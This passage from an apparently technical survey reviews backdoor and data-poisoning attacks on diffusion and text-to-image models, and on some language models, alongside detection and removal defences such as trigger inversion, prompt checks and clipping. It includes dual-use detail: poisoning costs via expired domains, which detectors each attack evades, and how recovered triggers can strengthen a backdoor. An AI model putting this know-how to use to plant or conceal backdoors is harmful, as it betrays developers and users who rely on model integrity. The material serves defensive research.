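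Getting poison into a collection of that size is cheap. Many image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the addresses have expired, so an attacker can buy them and put up different pictures. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, gives a cost of about $60 for poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or 40,000 images, which is twice the estimate above for corrupting one concept. However, the attacker can't change the captions in the list, so they would have to find enough expired addresses with captions about the right concept.

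The closest tests at this scale attacked CLIP rather than an image generator. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, of a local copy of LAION-400M, choosing images whose web domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. A CLIP model trained on the result misclassified the target picture 60 percent of the time. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisons captions instead, and its attack on a single picture reached its full effect with 35 poisoned samples.

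Research on language models suggests that scale offers little protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text. After clean post-training, their largest model still produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 93 percent of prompts with the more effective trigger.

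These findings may not carry over to image generators. In the copyright experiments, the same number of poisoned images had less effect as the clean data grew, and Nightshade needed more poisoned images for concepts with more clean images. A likely reason is that poisoned images for a common word compete with many clean examples, while those for a rare trigger compete with almost none. If so, a rare trigger in the captions would be the attack most likely to succeed at pretraining scale, and it is also the hardest to notice.

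Because these experiments test the weakest attacker, they are most relevant to models trained on scraped images or shared datasets. The evidence is strongest for people who fine-tune on a small collection from a stranger, where ten to a few hundred poisoned images can be enough to implant a backdoor. A developer who uses only licensed images faces less risk, but many developers now generate captions automatically, and *The Alignment Illusion* cites work in which an attacker poisons the captioning model instead.

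## Experiments on detecting backdoors

A defender may want to know whether a model contains a backdoor, or whether a particular input contains a trigger. Someone who has just downloaded a model can spend minutes or hours checking it for a backdoor, while a service that already runs the model must check every request for a trigger. Checking inputs can't show that a model has no backdoor, because the check finds nothing until a trigger arrives.

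Most methods for checking models deal with triggers in the starting noise, while most methods for checking inputs deal with triggers in the prompt.

### Recovering a trigger from a model

Truong and Le point out that a defender who suspects a classifier has a backdoor can try each label as the possible target. A generator can produce far too many different images for this, so the defender searches for the trigger instead, a method called trigger inversion. This method relies on the fixed pattern that a noise trigger adds to the mean of the starting noise.

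1. The defender starts with a random shift, which is an array of numbers the same size as the starting noise.
2. They add the shift to several samples of ordinary noise and run the model on them, for one denoising step or many.
3. A loss function measures how far the model's behaviour is from what a trigger would cause. It might measure how much the resulting images differ from one another, since a trigger should make them collapse towards one image.
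4. The defender calculates how each number in the shift affects the loss, adjusts the numbers to reduce it, and returns to the second step.
5. When the loss stops falling, the defender tests whether the recovered shift, or the set of images it produces, is abnormal.

The last step is necessary because the search returns some shift even when the model is clean. The fourth step normally requires the model's weights.

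An and colleagues published the first such method, Elijah, in 2024. As Truong and Le describe it, Elijah uses only the first denoising step and searches for a shift δ for which the denoiser's average output is about 0.5 δ. The theory of BadDiffusion explains the 0.5. In the earlier one-pixel example, the trigger was −0.5. At the first step, an ideal clean denoiser treats almost all of its input as noise, so if the noise has a mean of −0.5, its average output is also −0.5. A BadDiffusion denoiser outputs −0.25 on average, because its training target is the noise plus half the trigger. In a clean model, only a shift of zero meets the condition, so the search should end near zero.

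The same calculation suggests a weakness in Elijah. A VillanDiffusion backdoor trained for ODE samplers needs a correction about twice as large, so its average output for the example pixel is −0.5, the same as a clean denoiser's, and the first step contains no evidence of the trigger. This probably helps explain why Elijah did worst on VillanDiffusion models in both of the retests described below.

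TERD, which Mo and colleagues also published in 2024, adds the same candidate shift to two different samples of noise and compares the denoising results. With the right shift, both samples should denoise to the same target. TERD then generates the suspected target and uses it to improve the estimate of the trigger. It classifies the model as clean or backdoored using the recovered shift, which is almost zero for a clean model.

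Truong and Le's own framework, PureDiffusion, extends Elijah's idea to the first 50 denoising steps. It looks for the shift that minimises

L = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t δ‖²

where λ_t is the share of the trigger in the denoiser's output at step t. A second loss, similar to TERD's, then compares pairs of runs. The first loss finds shifts that activate the backdoor reliably, and the second brings them closer to the attacker's original trigger.

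The values of λ_t depend on the attack. Truong and Le derive a separate formula for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, so the defender has to guess which attack to look for. For a defender who doesn't know the model's noise schedule, they suggest planting a known backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and measuring λ_t there. They call this a grey-box setting, in which the defender has no access to the weights, but training a copy of the model requires its weights.

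Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-Cleanse*, avoid λ_t altogether. They run the whole generation process and adjust the shift to minimise

ℓ = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of finished images) + w × (penalty for implausible images)

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the images' CLIP encodings, and w keeps the two parts of the loss at a similar size. The penalty is necessary because some shifts reduce variety even in a clean model. These natural triggers usually produce plain colours or meaningless noise, whereas an attacker's target is normally a recognisable picture. The penalty therefore applies to images whose pixel values are extremely uniform or extremely random. Without it, average detection accuracy fell from 97–100 percent to 51–75 percent, depending on the attack.

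Jiang and colleagues flag a model if at least half of the images made with the recovered shift are nearly alike. PureDiffusion has two tests and flags a model that fails either one. The image test compares how much the images vary with and without the shift, and the shift test compares the values in the shift with those recovered from clean models. When Truong and Le planted backdoors with three targets each, the image test alone was right 66 percent of the time, because the triggered images were no longer all alike. When the trigger resembled ordinary noise, the shift test alone was right 47 percent of the time. Together, the tests were right about 98 percent of the time in both cases.

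Under the rule Truong and Le describe, either test is enough to flag a model, so adding a second test can't reduce false alarms. But in the experiment with three targets, they report false alarms for 6.8 percent of clean models with the image test alone and only 1.1 percent with both tests. The two figures can't both come from the same models under that rule.

### How well the model checks work

Truong and Le compared PureDiffusion with Elijah and TERD on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, most of which generated 32 by 32 pixel images. They used standard triggers from the original attacks, such as a grey box, and difficult ones, including warning signs and a larger stop sign. The table shows how often each method classified a model correctly.

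| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, standard | 75% | 97% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion, difficult | 33% | 41% | 95% |
| TrojDiff, standard | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, difficult | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| VillanDiffusion, standard | 28% | 91% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, difficult | 28% | 33% | 83% |

Labeling every model clean would be correct 33 percent of the time, so several of these results don't show useful detection. For VillanDiffusion with difficult triggers, TERD missed 94 percent of the backdoored models and PureDiffusion missed 24 percent. Elijah and TERD also had trouble recovering triggers when the poison rate was only about 10 percent.

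Jiang and colleagues tested Diff-Cleanse and Elijah on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, including generators of 256 by 256 pixel portraits and a latent diffusion model. Diff-Cleanse classified between 97 and 100 percent of the models correctly in every group. Elijah classified 50 percent of the latent diffusion models correctly and 100 percent of the BadDiffusion models. Truong and Le report 75 percent for Elijah on BadDiffusion models. The better result may be due to the classifier that Jiang and colleagues gave Elijah, which was trained on known clean and backdoored models.

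Elijah correctly classified every model in one group, portrait generators that VillanDiffusion had backdoored for ODE samplers, but the triggers it recovered never produced the target. Jiang and colleagues consider this a practical weakness, because a defender without a picture of the target has little reason to trust the classification. The triggers that Diff-Cleanse recovered produced the target 83 to 100 percent of the time when the target was a single image, and a little over 70 percent of the time when it was a class such as horses.

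The results for class targets need some caution. Jiang and colleagues counted two images as alike at a similarity of 0.9 when the target was one image, but at 0.75 when it was a class. A real defender doesn't know which kind of target to expect, and using the looser threshold for every model might flag more clean ones.

The checks are fast for small models. Diff-Cleanse took two to eight minutes per model on a data-centre graphics card, whereas training such a model took 18 to 51 hours. PureDiffusion took about 40 seconds on a high-end gaming card. Checking a model the size of Stable Diffusion would take longer, because every round of the search runs the denoiser many times and keeps a record of each step.

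Trigger inversion can also help an attacker. In nearly half of Truong and Le's test cases, the recovered trigger worked better than the original. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that recovered triggers often looked quite different from the originals but still worked. Planting one trigger therefore creates many inputs that activate the backdoor. A defender needs to find only one of them, but an attacker can use the same search to find one that works better than the original. Truong and Le report that a trigger strengthened in this way worked every time after 20 passes of backdoor training, while the original worked only about 90 percent of the time after 100 passes.

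Truong and Le, and Jiang and colleagues, tested these methods only against triggers in the starting noise. A text-to-image model could pass all four checks and still contain any of the prompt backdoors described earlier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* that searching for prompt triggers is much harder because there are so many possible prompts and the parts of the model interact in complex ways. Most defences for text-to-image models therefore examine each prompt as it arrives.

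### Checking the starting noise

Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, check the starting noise without running the model at all. They sort its values into 50 bins and calculate

D = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the share of the input's values in bin i and q_i is the share for ordinary noise. D is zero if the shares match exactly. Even two samples of ordinary noise differ slightly, so Sui and colleagues set the threshold three standard deviations above the average for clean noise, which lets about 99.8 percent of clean inputs pass.

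On CIFAR-10, DisDet's threshold was 0.067. Noise with TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger scored 0.183 on average, and noise with BadDiffusion's eyeglasses trigger scored 0.269. DisDet detected every triggered input in these tests and in similar ones with small portraits. Sui and colleagues did not specifically study triggers confined to a patch, such as TrojDiff's white square.

Truong and Le criticize DisDet for assuming that the defender already has candidate triggers. This is a fair objection to using DisDet to check a model, but a service can use it to check the noise its customers send. The more serious limitation is that few services accept noise from customers, and one that does could remove the danger by generating its own. DisDet also can't be applied directly to a trigger in a photograph that someone uploads for repair, since even a photograph without a trigger doesn't have the distribution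 of noise.

### Checking the prompt

The three older prompt detectors in the comparisons below each measure a different side effect of a trigger.

UFID, by Guan and colleagues, needs only the finished images. It makes several slightly altered versions of the prompt, generates an image from each, and measures how similar the images are. If the prompt is clean, the images should vary somewhat, but a backdoor may produce the same target every time. The method is slow because it generates several images for each prompt. Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Sentinel*, say it takes 200 runs of the denoiser, compared with 50 for an ordinary image in their tests.

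T2IShield (a different Wang et al., 2024) examines the cross-attention scores, which form a map of the image for each word in the prompt. In a normal prompt for a dog on a beach, the maps for "dog" and "beach" differ. A trigger that takes over the image can make all the maps look alike. T2IShield has a simple test that measures how much the maps differ overall and a more detailed one that compares how they vary together.

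NaviT2I (Zhai and colleagues, 2025) masks one word at a time and measures how much the model's neuron activations change during the first denoising step. It adjusts for how much the word contributes to the prompt's meaning, since removing "dog" should matter more than removing "the". If one word still has an unusually large effect, the detector flags the prompt. The method took about seven denoiser runs per prompt in Wang and colleagues' comparison, and longer prompts take more.

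Li and colleagues tested all three on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five attacks. They report accuracy and AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Attack | UFID | T2IShield, detailed test | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| Rickrolling | 37.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
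| BadT2I | 28.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| EvilEdit | 49.0% | 45.0% | 70.8% |
| IBA | 13.7% | 5.5% | 54.9% |

IBA is a newer attack whose trigger is the structure of a sentence rather than a particular word. The very low scores for UFID and T2IShield mean that clean prompts usually looked more suspicious than triggered ones. The triggered prompts did stand out, but in the opposite direction from the one these detectors flag. A detector that flagged unusual prompts in either direction could have caught many of them.

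### Learning what normal generation looks like

Three methods from 2026 rely more or less fully on measuring how the model behaves on clean prompts and flagging departures from that behaviour, so the defender needs no examples of triggers.

Li and colleagues' own detector, SET, disturbs the cross-attention on purpose and measures the response. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor s before the softmax:

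R_s = softmax(s · QKᵀ/√d) V

A large factor s makes each region of the image take its information almost entirely from the best-matching word, while a small s spreads the influence more evenly across words. SET uses five factors between 0.2 and 20 during the first five denoising steps. For each factor, step and layer, it records the mean squared difference between the output R_s and the normal output R_1. A small network maps these differences to a point, and SET uses 1,000 clean prompts to train the network and fit a sphere around the points for normal behaviour. It classifies a prompt as triggered if its point lies outside the sphere.

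Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem. When s is close to 1, the average difference is approximately Γ(s − 1)², where Γ may differ between clean and triggered prompts. If Γ differs, so do the average responses of the two groups. Only experiments can establish whether it does. The theorem also covers only small changes in s, whereas SET uses large ones.

SET's accuracy was between 97 and 99 percent on VillanDiffusion, Rickrolling and BadT2I, but only 65 percent on EvilEdit and IBA. Its AUROC on IBA was still 93 percent, so it ranked most triggered prompts above clean ones, but the boundary of the sphere was in the wrong place. The defender can't easily correct this, because finding the right boundary would require examples of triggered prompts.

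Wang and colleagues designed their detector, TNC-Detect, for an outside auditor who isn't allowed to see a company's weights. The company supplies a log of the noise that the denoiser predicted at each step, and 500 clean prompts for comparison. The auditor calculates how much the prediction changes from one step to the next:

TNC_t = MSE(ε_t, ε_{t−1})

For clean prompts this value follows a fairly stable course, but a backdoor can make it jump when the generation turns towards the target. The detector flags a prompt if the value at any step in the chosen range exceeds

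τ_t = μ_t + k_t σ_t

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation for clean prompts. The multiplier k_t varies between 2.5 and 6. It is low in the early steps, where clean prompts vary a lot, and higher later on, because checking many steps with a low threshold would cause too many false alarms.

TNC-Detect was right 91 to 96 percent of the time on BadT2I and VillanDiffusion, and about 75 percent of the time on EvilEdit and a DreamBooth personalisation attack. It added almost no overhead to image generation. The audit depends on the company providing complete, unfalsified logs.

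In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, a different team, Li and colleagues, combine several kinds of evidence. Their detector, NDDL, summarises the cross-attention, the half-finished image and the predicted noise at every step in a list of numbers r_t. These include how concentrated the attention is and how quickly the image is changing. A network trained on clean prompts predicts the next list, and the detector measures the error:

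E_t = (1/d) ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

Here r̂ is the prediction and d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the errors over windows of a few steps and uses the window with the largest average, because averaging over the whole run could hide a brief anomaly.

The team tested NDDL with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its accuracy was between 97 and 99 percent on BadT2I, EvilEdit, MasqLoRA, Rickrolling and STEBA, another 2026 attack. The team reports that NDDL also outperformed the older detectors on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a transformer denoiser, NDDL was 91 percent accurate on Rickrolling, compared with 84 percent for NaviT2I and 42 percent for UFID.

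NDDL was right 99 percent of the time on BadT2I when it used the attention, the image and the noise together, but only 59 to 64 percent of the time when it used just one of them. The middle steps of the process were the most informative. NaviT2I examines only the first step, but the anomalies in the personalisation attack appear later. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason NaviT2I was right just 53 percent of the time on that attack.

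NDDL can also help locate the trigger. It replaces each word in a suspicious prompt with several words that carry little meaning, such as fillers, and checks whether the error falls. It identified every word of the trigger in 99 percent of prompts with one-word triggers and 89 percent of those with whole-sentence triggers.

### Why the target matters

A detector works only if the backdoor disturbs the regularity that the detector measures, which depends largely on the kind of target. If the trigger replaces the whole image with one fixed picture, the outputs become alike, the words in the prompt lose their separate roles, and the generation departs from its normal course early. If the trigger only turns a dog into a cat, the background, lighting and composition can vary as before, so comparing the outputs should reveal little. The same should hold for a change of style, which affects the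 whole picture but lets its content vary.

The five detectors Wang and colleagues tested, counting T2IShield's two tests separately, averaged 84 percent accuracy on VillanDiffusion, which produces a fixed picture, and 58 percent on EvilEdit, which swaps an object. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds UFID suited to attacks that take over the whole image but weaker against those that change only part of it. It also reports that the similarity between attention maps, on which T2IShield depends, doesn't appear with textual inversion or EvilEdit.

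The model checks show the same dependence. PureDiffusion's image test worked less well when a backdoor had three targets, and Diff-Cleanse needed a looser threshold for classes of images.

Some of the poor results for EvilEdit may have a simpler cause, which is that its trigger often fails. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the trigger produced the target only 47 percent of the time, and Chew and colleagues found that it stopped working altogether when they replaced short prompts with longer, realistic captions. A detector that measures a backdoor's effects can't detect the trigger when it fails. If half of the test prompts contained the trigger, a detector that caught every activated backdoor and raised no false alarms would be right about 73 percent of the time, close to TNC-Detect's actual 74 percent. Trigger failure doesn't explain TNC-Detect's similar score on the personalisation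 attack, where the trigger worked 93 percent of the time.

The next table summarises what each detector requires and where it fails. The accuracy figures for UFID, T2IShield and NaviT2I come from the tests of SET and TNC-Detect.

| Detector | Access needed | Regularity it relies on | Accuracy where it works | Weak or untested cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | Weights | First output contains half the trigger | 75–100% on BadDiffusion | VillanDiffusion, difficult triggers |
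| TERD | Weights | Different noises lead to the same target | 91–97% | Difficult triggers |
| Diff-Cleanse | Weights | Finished images become alike | 97–100% | Class targets need a looser threshold |
| PureDiffusion | Weights | Trigger disappears gradually over many steps | 95–100% | VillanDiffusion with difficult triggers |
| DisDet | Starting noise | Ordinary noise has a known distribution | 100% of triggers caught | Triggers in prompts or photographs |
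| UFID | Finished images | Images stay alike when the prompt changes | 92–100% on VillanDiffusion | Rickrolling, BadT2I, EvilEdit, IBA |
| T2IShield | Attention maps | Trigger makes the maps alike | 98% on Rickrolling | EvilEdit, IBA, personalisation |
| NaviT2I | Neuron activations | One word has an unusual early effect | 88–94% | EvilEdit, IBA, personalisation |
| SET | Weights, 1,000 clean prompts | Normal response to altered attention | 97–99% | EvilEdit, IBA |
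| TNC-Detect | Noise logs, 500 clean prompts | Predicted noise changes smoothly | 91–96% | EvilEdit, personalisation |
| NDDL | Weights, clean prompts | Normal course of the whole generation | 97–99% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Untested on IBA and personalisation |

Researchers have since designed attacks specifically against such detectors and report evading some of them. In the paper that introduced DisDet, for example, Sui and colleagues also report an attack that evades it.

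Even without such attacks, it is hard to say which prompt detector is best, because the three 2026 papers report conflicting accuracy figures for the older detectors. The table compares the papers' figures for the same detectors and attacks.

| Detector and attack | Tests of SET | Tests of TNC-Detect | Tests of NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID on BadT2I | 50% | 51% | 72% |
| UFID on EvilEdit | 52% | 54% | 63% |
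| T2IShield on BadT2I | 97% | 51% | 85% |
| T2IShield on EvilEdit | 50% | 49% | 85% |
| NaviT2I on BadT2I | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | 61% | 63% | 95% |

NDDL's 98.5 percent on EvilEdit is not directly comparable with the 65 percent for SET or the 74 percent for TNC-Detect. All three papers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, but the tests of SET and TNC-Detect used captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs, while the tests of NDDL used prompts that people had written for an image generator. The attacks probably also differed in their targets and in how reliably the triggers worked. All three older detectors did better on EvilEdit in the NDDL tests, which suggests that the version of the attack used there was easier to detect.

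## Experiments on removing backdoors and comparing defences

The simplest remedy for a backdoored model is to replace it with a clean one. The defences described here are for people who have no clean version or who only suspect a backdoor. They try to make the model safe to use by changing the sampler, the weights or the prompt.

### Clipping the image estimate

Chou and colleagues found the first defence by accident while testing BadDiffusion. At each step of generation, the denoiser's prediction implies an estimate of the finished image:

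x̂_0 = [x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)] / √(ᾱ_t)

Real pixel values lie between −1 and 1. Inference-time clipping replaces any estimated value outside this range with the nearest limit. The sampler then calculates the next image from the current one and the clipped estimate x̃_0:

x_{t−1} = [√α_t (1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) x_t + √(ᾱ_{t−1}) β_t x̃_0] / (1 − ᾱ_t) + σ_t z

The BadDiffusion paper has a minus sign before the second term, which must be a mistake. With a plus sign and no clipping, the formula is the ordinary DDPM step.

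With the grey box trigger, the hat target and a 20 percent poison rate, clipping raised the MSE from 0.00001 to 0.109, while the FID hardly changed (8.90 with clipping, 8.89 without). The model therefore no longer drew an exact hat, and its normal images were as good as before. Some trace of the hat remained, since the structural similarity to the target was 0.28 and unrelated images score close to 0. With another target, a pattern in the corner of the image, the similarity rose from 0.33 at a 20 percent poison rate to 0.59 at 70 percent, so clipping protected less against the backdoor when the poison rate was higher.

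Chou and colleagues suspected that clipping weakens the trigger and returns the generation to its normal course, but they left the mechanism to later work. The one-pixel example from the theory section supports their guess. The triggered noise has a mean of −0.5, and the backdoored denoiser's output has a mean of about −0.25. At the first step √(ᾱ_t) is about 0.0064, so the estimate of the finished pixel is about −0.25 / 0.0064, or −39. No image contains such a pixel, but the backdoor depends on this estimate to hold the mean at −0.500. Clipping changes the estimate to −1, so the mean moves to −0.495, as it would with a clean denoiser, and the shift fades over hundreds of steps.

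The same calculation gives a different result for a backdoor trained for ODE samplers, whose correction is twice as large. The estimate is then approximately

x̂_0 = x′_0 − (1 − √(ᾱ_t)) r

For the example pixel, with a target of 1 and r of −0.5, this value never exceeds 1.5. Reducing it to 1 is a small change, so clipping should do little to stop the backdoor.

In the BadDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues warned that clipping would probably not withstand more advanced attacks. A few months later they tested it against their own VillanDiffusion. The next table compares results with and without clipping for models backdoored with the stop sign trigger and the hat target at a 20 percent poison rate.

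| Model and sampler | FID without | FID with | MSE without | MSE with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, DDPM | 8.17 | 8.10 | 0.0003 | 0.168 |
| VillanDiffusion, UniPC | 8.97 | 110.76 | 0.0001 | 0.0055 |
| VillanDiffusion, Heun | 7.15 | 110.51 | 0.0001 | 0.0046 |
| No backdoor, UniPC | 11.15 | 185.20 | 0.241 | 0.233 |
| No backdoor, Heun | 12.14 | 177.35 | 0.241 | 0.234 |

With the fast samplers, clipping ruined the normal images but left the hat target almost intact. At a 5 percent poison rate with UniPC, clipping made the stop sign trigger work better for all five targets. For the hat, the MSE fell from 0.025 to 0.008.

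Chou and colleagues conclude that clipping is not an ideal defence for most ODE samplers. They are probably right, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the table, because clipping also ruined the models that had no backdoor. This is probably because the VillanDiffusion paper describes clipping every half-finished image x_t, whereas BadDiffusion's formula clips the estimate of the finished image. A half-finished image is mostly noise for much of the process, and about 32 percent of the values in standard normal noise lie outside the range from −1 to 1. Clipping them reduces the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.72, so the denoiser receives noise unlike any in its training. The DDPM results in the comparison come from the earlier BadDiffusion paper, so the test seems to have changed both the sampler and the defence.

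A fairer test would use an ODE sampler and clip the estimate of the finished image. DDIM would suit this well because its usual formula already contains that estimate, but it is missing from the clipping results. Some of the PNDM results are also doubtful because they are identical with and without clipping at a 70 percent poison rate with the stop sign and the hat, so the clipping was probably not switched on.

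The two papers and the calculation indicate that clipping can disable a backdoor that depends on impossible pixel estimates, and that it has almost no downside with the DDPM sampler. An attacker who trains for ODE samplers doesn't need such estimates, so clipping is not a reliable defence for the many users who prefer fast samplers.

### Looking for backdoor neurons

Chou and colleagues also tried adversarial neuron pruning, a defence designed for classifiers. Its premise is that a backdoored classifier will collapse to the attacker's label when its weights are perturbed in the right way. The neurons most sensitive to the perturbation are then candidates for removal. In the BadDiffusion tests, they only searched for a perturbation that would make the model generate the backdoor target, and did not remove any neurons.

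The original method scales each disturbance to the size of the weight, which made the calculation numerically unstable in a diffusion model. The adapted version therefore used disturbances of a fixed maximum size and a different optimiser. The table shows how far the revealed image was from the true target after each pass of the search, for a model with a 5 percent poison rate. Lower values are better.

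| Learning rate | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.106 |
| 0.0002 | 0.114 | 0.135 | 0.151 | 0.158 | 0.163 |

At the middle rate, the search approached the target and then moved away from it, ending with a black image. At double that rate, the result got worse with every pass. The lowest error in any test was 0.013, for a model with a 50 percent poison rate, but that search also collapsed one pass later. A defender would have to stop the search when the error is lowest, but calculating the error requires a copy of the target. Chou and colleagues call the method unstable.

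Pruning may still work for a defender who has already recovered the trigger, because they can compare the neurons' activity with and without it. In *BackdoorDM*, Lin and colleagues made this comparison for two backdoored models. In the BadDiffusion model, some neurons in the first layers were much more active with the trigger than without it at the start of generation, and the difference then declined. They suggest that a small group of neurons may carry the backdoor, as in earlier work on classifiers. In a Stable Diffusion model backdoored with DreamBooth, the neurons differed less from one another, and the trigger's effect grew during generation. If this holds for other prompt backdoors, they would be harder to remove by pruning without damaging the rest of the model.

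### Repairing the weights with a known trigger

Diff-Cleanse, the detector by Jiang and colleagues, recovers a trigger from the noise and then prunes neurons to remove the backdoor.

Elijah retrains the model instead. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the method reduces the shift that the recovered trigger causes while trying to preserve the model's utility. The shift should then fade during generation, as it does in a clean model, and the sampler should produce an ordinary image.

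The quality of the recovered trigger limits both repairs. Elijah sometimes recovered triggers that never produced the target, and a model retrained to ignore such a trigger may still respond to the attacker's. Even a recovered trigger that works may differ greatly from the original, so a defender should search the repaired model for triggers again before trusting it.

For a prompt trigger, the backdoored model can serve as its own teacher, because it still behaves normally when the trigger is absent. The defender freezes one copy of the denoiser, ε_0, and trains another, ε_θ, to minimise

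‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c′) − ε_0(x_t, t, c)‖² + ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_0(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here c is the encoding of a clean prompt and c′ is the encoding of the same prompt with the trigger. The first term trains the new copy to treat the triggered prompt like the clean one, and the second keeps its other behaviour unchanged. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. The training here resembles what Struppek and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, except that the harmless output replaces the target.

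A backdoored model is an imperfect teacher for distillation if the backdoor has also damaged its normal behaviour. Distilling Chen and Zhu's model, for example, would remove the trigger but preserve the mistakes with black-and-white prompts.

T2IShield is a faster way to repair a model. It detects a triggered prompt, identifies the trigger within it, and edits the model to treat the trigger as an empty string. In the simplified formula for EvilEdit, this would mean replacing the target's encoding c* with the encoding of an empty prompt. The edit hardly affects ordinary users if the trigger is an odd character. But if the trigger is a common adjective, as in MasqLoRA, that adjective would stop working in everyone's prompts, and words with similar encodings would also lose some of their effect.

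The repair also depends on the first two stages. For example, T2IShield often misses EvilEdit triggers, and in those cases it never reaches the repair. With SemBD, there is no single word to erase because the trigger is a whole scene.

### Changing the prompt

A service can also leave the model alone and change every prompt slightly before using it. This protects against an unknown backdoor and doesn't require the weights. Lin and colleagues describe four changes from a 2024 defence by Chew and colleagues:

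- replacing words with synonyms, chosen by the similarity of their encodings
- translating from English into Spanish
- replacing letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble
- deleting, swapping or inserting characters at random

Each change works better against some triggers than others. Replacing lookalike letters should stop most of the triggers in Struppek and colleagues' attack and leaves an English prompt otherwise intact, but it does nothing against a trigger made of ordinary words. Replacing words with synonyms may remove those triggers. However, SemBD's backdoor also responds to paraphrases, so a defence that keeps a prompt's meaning may leave that trigger in place.

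Random spelling changes are less predictable for the attacker, but they can also damage the words the user cares about. The defender has to choose how much to change the prompt, because a small change may leave the trigger in place and a large one may produce a picture the user didn't ask for.

PEPPER (Chew et al., 2025) also rewrites the prompt before generation. Chew and colleagues found that EvilEdit stopped working in longer, realistic captions. This suggests that rewriting can help even if the trigger survives, because other words may dilute its effect. Rewriting should work best against weak backdoors. An attacker who expects it could train the backdoor on many long, varied captions, much as SemBD trains on paraphrases.

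### What a common test adds

Researchers usually test a new attack or defence with their own settings, which makes results hard to compare. *BackdoorDM* puts published attacks and defences into one framework. Lin and colleagues describe every attack as a way of minimising

L = α L_text + β L_noise + γ L_utility

The first two terms train the response to a trigger in the prompt or in the noise, and the third preserves normal behaviour. BadDiffusion has α = 0, and most of the prompt attacks have β = 0. The benchmark divides attacks that aim to change the prompt's meaning into three types, depending on whether the trigger adds, removes or replaces content. A separate classification covers the five kinds of target introduced at the start. Added objects were a new category, and Lin and colleagues give examples such as an unrequested zebra beside a dog.

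GPT-4o scores most of the prompt attacks by answering questions about each image. For a prompt for three black dogs, it derives questions such as whether the image contains a dog, whether there are three dogs and whether the dog is black. The score is the share of positive answers. For triggered prompts, one question checks for the target, and the others check whether the image still matches the rest of the prompt.

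The table shows the results for attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that are meant to turn a dog into a cat. "Rest preserved" is the preservation success rate.

| Attack | Success, image classifier | Success, GPT-4o | Rest preserved | FID | Time to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95% | 97% | 6% | 19.3 | 5 minutes |
| Textual inversion | 76% | 89% | 30% | 18.4 | 39 minutes |
| EvilEdit | 37% | 61% | 85% | 17.7 | 17 seconds |
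| DreamBooth | 43% | 51% | 60% | 38.3 | 44 minutes |
| BadT2I | 25% | 40% | 82% | 18.0 | 3.9 hours |

Rickrolling ranks first by attack success and EvilEdit third. But Rickrolling almost always lost the rest of the prompt, which makes it easier to notice. EvilEdit preserved the most of the prompt and was by far the quickest. The comparison is slightly unfair to Rickrolling, because the benchmark used the version designed to replace the whole prompt.

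The two judges give nearly the same success rates for Rickrolling, but GPT-4o's rates for EvilEdit and BadT2I, the two attacks that preserve the most of the scene, are more than one and a half times the classifier's. The classifier has to assign one label to the whole picture, so it may label the table and miss the cat sitting on it. With clean prompts, it recognised the right animal only about half the time. Earlier studies that relied on such a classifier may therefore have underestimated the attacks that are hardest for users to notice.

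Changing the target can affect the success rate as much as changing the attack. BadT2I succeeded 40 percent of the time when the target was to swap an object, 91 percent when it was to make the picture black and white, and nearly 100 percent when it was to add a patch. Lin and colleagues suggest that targets are easier to achieve when they don't conflict with the prompt. An average success rate for BadT2I would hide these differences.

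Some attacks that target a fixed image did much worse in the common benchmark than in their original papers. At a 10 percent poison rate, TrojDiff had an MSE of 0.07, whereas Chen and colleagues reported about 0.00001 for their single-image target. BadDiffusion had an MSE of 0.02, about twice the highest value in its own paper at that rate. The targets and the amount of training differed, but the gap still matters because an attack that needs careful tuning is harder for others to use. An attack with a trigger designed to be invisible did worst, with an MSE of 0.095 and an FID of 58, compared with an FID of 18 for BadDiffusion.

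Some of the benchmark's conclusions go further than its data. Lin and colleagues say that the caption version of VillanDiffusion sacrifices a lot of image quality, citing its FID of 28.8 against 13.5 for the noise version. The first figure comes from Stable Diffusion and celebrity portraits, and the second from a small CIFAR-10 model, so they can't be compared this way.

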